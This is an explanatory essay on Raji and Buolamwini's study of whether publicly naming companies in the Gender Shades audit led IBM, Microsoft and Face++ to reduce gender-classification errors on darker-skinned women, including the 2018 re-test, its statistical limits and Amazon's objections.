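# Actionable Auditing: Raji and Buolamwini's Study of Publicly Naming Companies over Biased Facial Analysis

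## How Gender Shades tested the companies and disclosed the results

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini asked whether publicly naming companies leads them to fix biased AI products. They examined the effects of Gender Shades, a 2018 study of how often commercial software mistook the gender of people in photographs. It named three companies: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies did fix their products, at least for the fault that Gender Shades had measured. Within seven months, all three released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Software from Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, which Gender Shades had not tested, still made many such errors, though Amazon disputed this finding.

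Gender Shades grew out of an art installation that Joy Buolamwini built as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. People controlled it by moving their heads, but its commercial face-tracking program worked so poorly for darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the installation, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is Black, later ran her own profile picture through four facial analysis demos. Two detected no face and two classified her as male, as she recalls in the Q&A on MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page. She made the subject her master's thesis to find out whether the problem was specific to her face. She then wrote it up with Timnit Gebru, who was a graduate student at Stanford at the time.

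### Facial analysis and facial recognition

Software can process faces in several ways. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face. Facial analysis infers an attribute, such as gender or age, from a single image. Facial recognition either compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks, or searches a gallery for a match, as police do with a picture of a suspect.

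Gender Shades tested gender classification, a facial analysis task, but many readers thought it tested facial recognition because the New York Times broke the story under the headline *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy* (Lohr, 2018). *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) cites that headline as an example of the confusion. A recognition system can fail by matching two different people or by failing to match two photos of one person. Neither mistake has a counterpart in gender classification, so the error rate for one task can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other. In her testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini used "facial analysis" more broadly, to include recognition. She urged lawmakers to regulate all facial analysis tasks, since software that reads skin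 type from a face can be used for racial profiling without identifying anyone.

### Testing a product from the outside

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ each sold gender classification through an application programming interface (API). A developer sent a photo to the company's model over the internet and got back a label, "female" or "male". IBM's API also returned a confidence score. Outsiders could see little else. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found no mention of training data in the companies' documentation and no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. So they ran a black-box audit, sending in photos whose correct labels they already knew and counting the mistakes. Such a test can show which people a product fails for, but gives little insight into why.

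Earlier black-box audits often used "sock puppets", invented users through whom researchers observe how a platform treats people. In Gender Shades, the auditors stood in for a developer instead. Raji and Buolamwini call this role a "carrier puppet", because a developer who builds the API into an app passes its errors on to the app's users. In their view, an auditor who queries the API directly knows that a wrong answer comes from the model and not from the app around it. An auditor who also uses the API as advertised runs less risk of breaching the company's terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. However, the audit doesn't measure how many errors reach the app's users. A developer might reduce that number by discarding low-confidence answers or having a person check them.

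Gender Shades tested Microsoft and IBM because they had large market shares and offered public demonstrations. It left out Google, which had no public gender classifier at the time. Earlier studies had found that recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on faces from their own region, and Buolamwini and Gebru added Face++ to see whether gender classification followed the same pattern. However, their photos came from African and Nordic parliaments, so they were poorly suited to testing this.

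### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Existing benchmarks, the sets of examples used to test models, contained too few darker-skinned women for a product's overall score to reveal poor performance on them. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a common benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

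Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Members of parliament are public figures, and government websites post their photos under permissive licences. These six countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are towards either the darker or the lighter end of the range of human skin colour. Women make up 44.6% of the set and darker-skinned people 46.4%. The smallest of the four groups, darker-skinned women, makes up 21.3%, or about 270 faces. Raji and Buolamwini call such a set "user-representative", meaning that it includes enough of each group to test, whatever that group's share of a product's users.

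The skin labels follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to assess how easily skin burns in the sun. It runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. A dermatologic surgeon assigned the definitive types from the photos. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a type estimated from a photo can easily be off by one. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. The scale is itself biased, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others perceive as white.

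Buolamwini and Gebru labeled each person in PPB "female" or "male", the only two gender labels the products could return. They based the labels on the person's name, title and appearance, so PPB records perceived gender and cannot be used to test how the products treat transgender or non-binary people. None of the companies explained whether its software was supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex.

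### The results of May 2017

The measure throughout is subgroup error, the percentage of a group's processed faces that a product assigned the wrong gender. Faces that a product failed to detect are not counted, so this problem, which Buolamwini had first encountered, does not raise a product's error rate.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
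|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The error gap, the difference in error rate between a product's worst and best groups, was 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft, just under 34 for Face++ and 34.4 for IBM. Almost none of this is visible in the last column. The companies could truthfully have advertised 88% to 94% accuracy, although darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the benchmark, accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's mistakes. Breaking the results down by gender alone or skin type alone would also have missed much of the disparity. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so only women had a higher error rate with darker skin. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products erred more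 than 46% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Photo quality is unlikely to explain the gap in error rates. The Nordic portraits tended to have higher resolution and steadier poses than the African ones, and cameras often expose lighter skin better, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, compared with at most 1.6% for lighter-skinned people of either sex. The comparison group was small, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but chance is also unlikely to explain differences this large.

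Skin colour may still not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru allowed that it might correlate with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. According to Qiu and colleagues, a later study by Muthukumar and colleagues attributed more of the difference to face shape and make-up than to skin tone. The cause mattered more to how the companies could fix their products than to the complaint against them, since the products failed the same women either way.

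### From private notice to public naming

Raji and Buolamwini modelled their account of the Gender Shades disclosure on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-established practice in computer security. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, who checks the report and prepares a fix before the public is told. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann et al., 2017) contrasts this with "full disclosure", in which the finder publishes everything at once, sometimes without warning the vendor. Supporters of full disclosure argue that it lets customers protect themselves and demand a repair. The argument for waiting is that news of an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers. The coordinated approach remains standard practice; in July 2026, the US National Security Agency and American, Japanese and Dutch partners published guidance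 on running such programmes (NSA, 2026).

Raji and Buolamwini proposed that auditors treat bias as the same kind of defect, one that threatens people's dignity or access to opportunity, and follow a similar procedure called "coordinated bias disclosure". Gender Shades applied this procedure as follows.

1. In May 2017 the auditors tested the three products and documented the errors.
2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ with the company names removed, and told them when publication would follow. (Buolamwini's page of questions and answers gives the date as 22 December.)
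3. On 9 February 2018 the results became public with the names included. Lohr's article in the New York Times linked to the full paper, and a website, a video and charts presented the findings to people who would never read it.
4. On 24 February Buolamwini presented the study, again with names, to researchers, industry staff and policymakers at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency.

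The companies had a little over seven weeks between the private notice and the newspaper article. Householder and colleagues say that no single waiting period is right and that conference dates often determine the schedule. They also consider a vendor's failure to respond a reason to publish early. Face++ had not replied by 6 February, and publication went ahead as scheduled.

Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in research on bias. IBM sent a longer reply with test results for a forthcoming version of its service, and Buolamwini released it alongside the study. Security advisories normally include the vendor's response and any fix in the same way. Publishing the reply gave IBM credit for acting, though the accuracy figures were IBM's own. IBM also said in the reply that it had been working on the new version for nine months. That would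 mean the work began around May 2017, well before the private notice, which matters for any claim about the effect of naming. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had checked it against the questions Buolamwini raised.

The analogy with security is loose in one respect. Keeping a software flaw secret until it is fixed protects users from attackers, but darker-skinned women bear a gender classifier's errors whether or not anyone publishes them. The waiting period in a bias disclosure mainly benefits the company, which gets time to check the finding and prepare a repair. Waiting also lowers the risk of a hostile reaction to the auditors.

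### Why name several companies at once

Many audits before Gender Shades did not name the vendors they tested. Raji and Buolamwini object that this leaves the public with nobody to hold responsible for the problem. Customers don't know which supplier to leave, journalists don't know which company to call, and each vendor can assume that readers suspect another company. Other audits named a single company, which creates publicity but doesn't show whether the company is behind its rivals.

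Naming several companies on one benchmark publicly ranks them, and each company knows that its competitors and their customers have seen the results. Once one company announces a fix, the others must follow or be publicly known as the vendors whose products still fail. Raji and Buolamwini add that a story about several large companies gets more press coverage than a story about one, which increases the pressure on all of them.

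They also argue that the auditor should be a neutral third party, like an outside accountant, with no stake in any of the firms. Gender Shades only partly met this standard. By the time it was published, Gebru had moved from Stanford to a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research, which the paper disclosed on its first page, and Microsoft's product had come out best. Nothing suggests that her affiliation influenced the figures, which came from products that other developers could also query, but an auditor who depends on public trust would do better to avoid such ties.

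The case for naming several companies rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Gender Shades named companies, included rivals, warned them privately, reported a striking result and was accompanied by an article in a national newspaper. A single study cannot separate the effects of these factors.

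## The 2018 re-test and what it can prove

On 21 August 2018, six months after Gender Shades became public, Raji and Buolamwini ran the PPB photos through the products of five companies. Gender Shades had named IBM, Microsoft and Face++. It had not tested Amazon or Kairos, which served as a comparison. If naming leads companies to repair their products, Amazon and Kairos should have repaired theirs less.

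### Companies and measure

Raji and Buolamwini did not pick the unnamed companies at random. They chose Kairos, a small facial recognition firm, because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades and its chief executive had written an opinion piece on the subject for the news site TechCrunch. They chose Amazon after reports that it was promoting its facial recognition software to police.

Raji and Buolamwini followed the 2017 procedure closely so that the results would be comparable. The companies had not received the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) in the meantime, although Gender Shades contained enough information for a company to rebuild it. They again measured subgroup error, which leaves out faces that a product fails to detect.

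That omission can flatter a product. Microsoft's 2018 error rate for darker-skinned women, 1.52%, fits four mistakes among 263 or 264 faces. The PPB contains about 271 darker-skinned women, so the product probably failed to detect seven or eight of them. Counting those as failures would raise the rate to about 4%. (This is an inference from the published percentages, not a figure from the paper.)

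Both studies measured the share of each group that a product got wrong, although they describe their error rates differently. Buolamwini and Gebru defined theirs as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of faces labelled "female" that belong to men. Such a rate could not be compared with the 2018 figures, but their numbers show that they had only mislabelled the measure. Microsoft's 2017 error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men amount to about 61 women and 18 men. If those are the people the product misjudged, then 96.5% of the faces it labelled "female" were women's. That percentage is the positive predictive value, but Buolamwini and Gebru list it as the "true positive rate".

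### The results of August 2018

| Product | Error, all faces | Change since 2017 (points) | Error, darker-skinned women | Change since 2017 (points) | Error gap in 2017 (points) | Error gap in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.48% | −5.7 | 1.52% | −19.3 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 1.6% | −8.3 | 4.1% | −30.4 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 4.41% | −7.7 | 16.97% | −17.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
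| Kairos (unnamed) | 6.60% | unknown | 22.50% | unknown | unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon (unnamed) | 8.66% | unknown | 31.37% | unknown | unknown | 31.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop in error rate for darker-skinned women as "17.7% - 30.4%", meaning percentage points. In relative terms, Microsoft and Face++ eliminated about nine-tenths of their errors on this group, and IBM about half. IBM had reported a much lower error rate for its new version, but counted only high-confidence answers.

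All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. But the named companies' products had clearly improved on the same photos, which shows that the earlier errors were not an unavoidable result of poor image quality. The companies also narrowed their error gaps without losing overall accuracy.

Raji and Buolamwini describe "universal improvement" across the four groups at the named companies, but their table shows that Face++'s error on darker-skinned men rose by 0.6 points, from 0.7% to 1.3%. They also report that error on men as a whole fell by between 0.2 and 5.17 points, but the 0.2 appears to be a rise at Face++ with the sign lost. Neither slip matters much to the argument. The PPB includes about 317 darker-skinned men, so 0.6 points is two extra mistakes.

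### The missing baseline

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos has a larger gap because nobody had tested their products on the PPB in 2017. Amazon's 31.37% error rate could have fallen from, say, 45% a year earlier, or it could have stayed the same. Raji and Buolamwini concede that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed companies improved. Yet they also conclude that the audit reduced disparities much more effectively in the named companies' products than in the others, which depends on that unknown rate of improvement.

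To match Face++'s 30.4-point fall in its error rate on darker-skinned women, Amazon would have had to start from a rate of about 62%, and Kairos from about 53%. Both are worse than tossing a coin, so it is unlikely that either company improved as much as Face++. Matching IBM's 17.7-point fall would have required starting rates of 49% for Amazon and 40% for Kairos. Those are higher than any named company's rate in 2017, but they aren't absurd, since two of the named companies' products erred on about 47% of the women with the darkest skin. Amazon or Kairos may therefore have improved as much as IBM without anyone knowing.

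In an interview with The Markup, Buolamwini accounted for Amazon's missing baseline. She said the companies had reduced their gaps, except for Amazon, "which was not originally tested", and that Amazon's gap matched those of its worst competitors a year earlier. The data support this comparison between Amazon's gap in 2018 and other companies' gaps in 2017.

### Amazon and Kairos as a comparison group

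Even with a baseline, Amazon and Kairos would be an awkward comparison group, because both were already under pressure over bias. Kairos had taken up the issue by itself. Axios' *CEO of facial-recognition company calls police use "irresponsible"* (2018) reported that in June 2018 Kairos was compiling a labelled database of varied faces for training algorithms, which it planned to release free the following year. If the publicity around Gender Shades had already led Kairos to improve its product, the re-test would understate the study's overall effect, because some of it would appear in the comparison group.

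Amazon had been criticised by name, though not in Gender Shades. In July 2018 the Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, published a test of the company's facial recognition software. According to MIT Technology Review, the software was more likely to misidentify non-white members of Congress than white ones. Amazon's poor result in August is weak evidence that naming a single company achieves little, because the re-test came less than a month after the ACLU published its findings, which left little time to build and release a new model, and because the ACLU had tested a different task.

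The companies also differ in ways unrelated to naming. Kairos was far smaller than IBM or Microsoft and presumably had less money for collecting new photos. Amazon is a better match for IBM and Microsoft because its revenue and workforce were comparable. The three named companies can therefore be compared with only one large unnamed company, and its earlier accuracy is unknown.

### Naming or private warning?

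The main evidence for what prompted the named companies to improve is the timing of their releases. Raji and Buolamwini report that IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Microsoft announced its new version on 26 June 2018, 189 days after 19 December 2017, when the auditors privately sent their paper to the companies. The "seven months" in which all three companies released new versions must also start around then, because the original tests took place in May 2017, more than a year before the last release.

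| Company | Days after private notice | Release date implied | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 23 February 2018 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 26 June 2018 | 137 |
| Face++ | 190 | 27 June 2018 | 138 |

IBM released its new version two weeks after the New York Times article. IBM's Ruchir Puri told MIT News that the new model used half a million images, balanced by type, and a different underlying neural network. By the company's account, that work began months before the private notice, so neither the notice nor the article can have started it. At most, they affected when IBM released the model and how it checked the model beforehand.

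Microsoft and Face++ could have been responding to either the private notice or the publication, since both released their updates more than six months after the first and more than four months after the second. Microsoft had also told the auditors before publication that it was already working on accuracy. Little is known about Face++'s reasons. Raji and Buolamwini thought it seemed the least responsive of the companies, but they looked only at English-language company blogs and American media, so they could have missed a statement made in China.

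More precise dates would not fully solve the problem, because the private notice also told the companies when the results would be published. A company that rushed out a fix in January 2018 might have done so to avoid embarrassment in February. All three companies were warned and then named, and none was assured that its name would stay private, so the study cannot separate the effect of being named from the effect of being told about the fault.

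### Could the differences be chance?

With so few faces in each group, some of the differences between products could come from which parliamentarians happened to be in the benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru's figures for each country add up to 271 darker-skinned women. If each product processed all of them, the published error rates correspond to 46 mistakes for IBM, 61 for Kairos and 85 for Amazon. The paper does not include this calculation.

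A simple test treats the results as if each product had been given its own random sample of 271 women. For two products with error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/271 + p₂(1 − p₂)/271]

IBM's error rate is 5.5 points lower than Kairos's, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 12.2 points and includes zero, so the difference could be due to sampling error. IBM's lead over Amazon is 14.4 points, with a 95% interval from 7.3 to 21.5, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft and Face++ are so far ahead of the two unnamed companies, Kairos and Amazon, that no test is needed.

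This test is crude because the products in fact processed the same photos. A paired test would look only at the faces on which two products gave different results. The published percentages don't give that number, but they do limit what a paired test could show. Amazon made 39 more mistakes than IBM, which would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level however much their mistakes overlapped. Kairos made 15 more than IBM, which would be significant only if the two products gave different results for fewer than about 59 of the 271 women.

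Kairos, which was not named, had results closer to those of IBM, which was, than to those of Amazon, which was not, so the results do not split cleanly between named and unnamed companies. If IBM's improvement also began before anyone contacted the company, the evidence that naming had an effect comes mostly from Microsoft and Face++.

### Why Raji and Buolamwini still credit the audit

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that Gender Shades motivated the named companies to prioritize addressing bias. One of their reasons is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they released their new versions. IBM had also run its own version of the audit. Microsoft's announcement mentions "recent concerns" that commercial products performed best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women, but it includes Gender Shades only as a link at the end.

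Still, Microsoft described work aimed at the fault that Gender Shades had measured. The company expanded its training and benchmark data, began collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It said this had cut errors on darker-skinned men and women by up to 20 times. On the PPB, its error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14. A company already working on accuracy in general might have done this anyway, but the "recent concerns" are recognisably the findings of Gender Shades. This is the best evidence that the study influenced any of the three companies, though it doesn't show whether the private notice or the publicity mattered more.

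Raji and Buolamwini also point out that error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group that Gender Shades had highlighted, and least for lighter-skinned men. This is weaker evidence that the companies focused on darker-skinned women than it seems. The products had made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men in 2017, so any general upgrade would have produced its largest gains in the other groups. Relative changes, calculated here from the published rates, are more informative. Face++ cut its mistakes on darker-skinned women by 88% and its mistakes on everyone else by about three-quarters. Microsoft cut both by just over 90%. IBM halved its mistakes on darker-skinned women but cut those on everyone else from about 60 to 10, so darker-skinned women's share of its mistakes rose from 61% in 2017 to 82% in 2018. Only Face++ shows the pattern one would expect if a company had concentrated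 on the group in the headlines, and less is known about its motives than about those of the other two.

Raji and Buolamwini's remaining argument is that appearing in the same ranking put the companies under competitive pressure. Microsoft and Face++ released their updates a day apart, which could reflect that pressure or be a coincidence. They write only that such pressure "may have" contributed.

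Other authors have been less cautious. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents Gender Shades as an external audit that led to positive change and treats it as settled that exposing the gap "pressured companies to act". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) concludes more modestly that public evaluations "can prompt meaningful changes". That is reasonable for Microsoft but goes further than the evidence on IBM allows.

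### A design that could settle the matter

To isolate the effect of naming, auditors would need to test a larger set of comparable products before contacting any of the companies. They would then randomly assign each company to hear nothing, to receive a private report with a promise that its name would never be published, or to receive the same report and then be named. They would re-test every product at regular intervals, using new photos that the companies could not have trained on. The effect of the warning would be the difference in improvement between the companies warned privately and those told nothing, and the effect of naming would be the difference between the named companies and those only warned.

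The number of companies matters more than the number of photos. Suppose auditors had picked three of the five companies at random and named them. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so even if naming had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three named companies were the three that improved most. Naming four companies out of eight would reduce that chance to one in 70. Adding a group that received only a private warning would require even more companies, but few companies sell gender classification.

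Many auditors would also refuse to run such an experiment, because customers of the privately warned companies would never learn from them that the products they were buying failed darker-skinned women. The auditors could not keep the groups fully separate either, because companies read the news about their rivals, as Kairos did.

The auditors could have answered part of the question with a simpler design. If they had tested Amazon and Kairos in May 2017 without publishing the results, they could have compared those companies' rates of improvement in 2018 with those of the named companies. If they had also re-tested all five products just before publication, they would have known how much the companies had fixed before any of them was named.

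## Amazon's objections and what later tests found

In January 2019, the day after the paper and a New York Times article about it came out, Amazon called the study misleading. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made three main objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of Amazon's Rekognition face software, had not disclosed the confidence threshold they used, and had judged facial recognition by a facial analysis task. Wood was right that error rates for gender classification do not measure facial recognition. His points about the version and the threshold limit what readers can conclude from the audit's figures, but they don't show that the figures were wrong.

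In its *Note to Press*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported Amazon on all three points. In late March 2019, AI researchers defended the audit in an open letter that also called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* counted 26 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Others worked for Amazon's competitors. The number of signatories grew to about 45, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*, and to more than 70 by 2021, according to Johnson's *Black women, AI, and overcoming historical patterns of abuse*.

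### The outdated version

Wood wrote that Amazon had significantly improved Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the re-test. Amazon had then run the new version on more than 12,000 photos, covering 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy between the groups. Amazon also said it could not reproduce the audit's results.

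The update mattered to anyone choosing a product in January 2019, but the audit described what Amazon was selling in August 2018. Buolamwini also wrote in her reply that some customers keep using old versions of a product, and she asked how many had moved to the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

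She also objected that Amazon had disclosed too little about its test photos for anyone to assess the result. The open letter added that Amazon had compared ethnic groups, whereas the audit compared skin types. An average for African Americans, for example, could hide a higher error rate for the darkest-skinned women.

### A re-test after Amazon had been named

In 2021, Qiu and colleagues published new tests of Amazon's and Microsoft's gender classifiers. They used the PPB and a second dataset, MORPH, which contains mugshots labelled by race instead of skin type. They also tested a classifier they had built without using the PPB. The table gives their accuracy figures as error rates.

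| Classifier | Photos | Darker-skinned or African-American women | Darker-skinned or African-American men | Lighter-skinned or white women | Lighter-skinned or white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | PPB | 3.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | MORPH | 7.1% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | PPB | 4.1% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft | MORPH | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues' own | PPB | 19.6% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
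| Qiu and colleagues' own | MORPH | 17.2% | 1.6% | 7.8% | 0.7% |

Amazon's accuracy on darker-skinned women in the PPB had risen to 96.7%, or about nine mistakes among 271 women, compared with about 85 in August 2018. Amazon's product had clearly improved on these photos, as Wood said, but it is less clear that the audit caused the improvement. Amazon released its November 2018 update two months before the paper named the company publicly, and Qiu and colleagues' test can't show whether that update or a later one was responsible.

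The PPB figures from 2018 and 2021 may not be fully comparable. On MORPH, Qiu and colleagues counted a photo as an error if Microsoft's product gave no answer, while Raji and Buolamwini left such photos out. If Qiu and colleagues did the same on the PPB, this would explain why Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women seems to have risen from 1.52% to 4.1%, because the 2018 rate would have been about 4% with undetected faces included. Counting missing answers as errors could only make Amazon's improvement look smaller than it was.

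On the mugshots, Amazon's accuracy was 92.9% for African-American women and 97.9% for white women. A five-point difference would have shown up clearly in a test with 1,000 women from each group, yet Amazon had reported no significant difference in its own test. Amazon may have used easier photos, a different version of its software or only high-confidence answers. Outsiders could not tell, because Amazon's post gave no error rates for the groups.

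Qiu and colleagues also warn that companies may in effect have trained their products on the PPB. Gender Shades had made the benchmark famous, and its photos were available. A model trained on a benchmark can score well on it without getting better at classifying new faces.

The results are consistent with this suspicion but don't confirm it. Qiu and colleagues' own classifier, which had never seen the PPB, did slightly worse on its darker-skinned women than on the African-American women in MORPH, while Amazon's error rate was less than half as high on the PPB as on MORPH. But their classifier's error rate was also almost three times as high for white women in MORPH as for lighter-skinned women in the PPB, so error rates can differ a lot between the two sets for reasons other than training. Microsoft's error rate was about the same for darker-skinned women in the PPB as for African-American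 women in MORPH.

### Why audits of hosted models age

Wood's complaint about the version tested applies to any audit of a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company can replace the model at any time, and customers using the same API will then get results from the new one. Amazon's test of 12,000 photos, which was meant to rebut the audit, became outdated in the same way.

Research on language models, which companies also provide through APIs, shows how quickly this can happen. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models screen startup pitches for investment, varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. The first tests, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth had the same name but a significantly different pattern of bias. It still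 favoured founders from elite universities, though their advantage was about a fifth smaller. The retired models' successors also favoured these founders, to varying degrees.

So an audit may still be right about which group a product disadvantages even after its figures are out of date. Amazon's product, too, still did worst on darker-skinned women in the PPB and on African-American women in MORPH, though by a much smaller margin than in August 2018.

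Outsiders may not know when a result is out of date. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that provide their own AI models through APIs. None published enough information for an outsider to check that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety tests. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of the underlying model. It recorded upgrades in a public changelog, but an auditor who noted only the name could not tell which version had produced a result.

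Facchini proposes that every answer from an API identify the version that produced it, and that changes to a model trigger a new audit. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. According to Facchini, providers give anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring or changing a model.

### The confidence threshold

Many classifiers return a confidence score with each answer, such as "female, 85%". A customer can set a confidence threshold and ignore any answer that scores below it. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but leaves more faces unclassified. Suppose a product classifies 100 women and gets 17 wrong. It is at least 99% confident in 60 of its answers, and two of those 60 are wrong. A 99% threshold would cut the error rate from 17% to about 3%, but would leave 40 women unclassified.

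Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, however uncertain, using whichever gender the product rated more likely. When IBM ran its own version of the audit, it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% Raji and Buolamwini found for IBM in August 2018. ITIF cites the gap as evidence that their method exaggerated the problem, though it wrongly attributes the 16.97% to the original study, which found 34.7%.

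The threshold probably explains much of the difference, but IBM also used its own set of photos. The 3.46% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many women IBM left out. If a product gives lower confidence scores for darker-skinned women, a high threshold replaces some wrong answers with no answer, and the product still serves those women worse than others.

In his post, Wood presented Amazon's recommended 99% threshold as advice to police who use Rekognition to match faces. Amazon's documentation, as quoted by ITIF, also recommended at least 99% for classifying attributes such as gender if mistakes could harm the people in the photos. So the advice covered some uses of the feature the auditors tested. Wood considered a lower threshold reasonable for low-stakes uses, such as searching a photo catalogue.

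The audit shows what happens if a customer accepts every answer. A fuller audit would have reported error rates at several confidence thresholds, along with the share of each group left unclassified. The auditors could not have done this for every product, because only IBM's, of the three products in Gender Shades, returned a confidence score. Wood gave no error rate for darker-skinned women at the 99% threshold. His objection shows that the error rate depends on the threshold, but it does not show that the difference between groups disappears at a higher one.

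Buolamwini replied that a product can report high confidence in a wrong result. She also cited research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showing that people who use facial analysis often keep the default settings.

In facial recognition, the threshold applies to a score for how similar two faces look. Raising it reduces false matches between different people but increases missed matches between photos of the same person. In the NIST report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe a system set to allow one false match in 5,000 comparisons for one group. At the same threshold, the rate for another group might be five times as high. Raising the threshold enough to bring the second group's rate down to one in 5,000 would make the system miss more true matches in both groups.

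Amazon's documentation recommended that police use a 99% confidence threshold, but at least one police customer did not. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon told the news site Gizmodo, according to Biometric Update. The office later explained that it used Rekognition only to generate leads and that officers made the final decisions. Amazon nonetheless called the office's work a good example of what the technology could do.

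A search without a threshold returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the person isn't in the database. As Grother and colleagues point out, differences between groups in the software's false match rate then don't affect the length of the list. The outcome depends on how well people judge the candidates. The sheriff's statement therefore undermines Amazon's assurance that a high threshold protects people, but the audit's error rates still don't measure how often police misidentify someone.

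### Gender classification and facial recognition

Wood wrote that facial analysis and facial recognition use different technology and training data. ITIF agreed, adding that the press had confused the two and that the study gave no evidence of police using gender classification. Grother and colleagues later wrote that neither Gender Shades nor Raji and Buolamwini's paper had evaluated facial recognition, although people widely cited both as evidence that it was inaccurate.

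Buolamwini replied that the tasks are related, since both begin by detecting a face, and that police could use gender to narrow a search. In testimony to Congress, she cited a report by The Intercept that IBM had given New York police tools to search video for people by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. That supports her broader point that police can use facial analysis, although she didn't list gender among the attributes.

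She also argued in her testimony that a gender classifier has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, whereas a recognition system may have to find one face among millions. This shows that recognition can be a harder task, but not that its errors fall on the same groups of people. The open letter claimed only that bias in one system is "cause for concern" about the other. That is a good reason to test a company's recognition software, but the test still has to be done.

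Amazon reported one test of recognition. It searched the million images in the MegaFace dataset for matches to photos from parliamentary websites and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. Wood did not say how many true matches the software would have missed at that setting. The result also depends on whose photos were in the dataset. Grother and colleagues cite a study in which false matches were about 100 times as common between people of the same age, sex and race as between people paired at random. If MegaFace contained few darker-skinned women, the software would have had few chances to mistake one for another.

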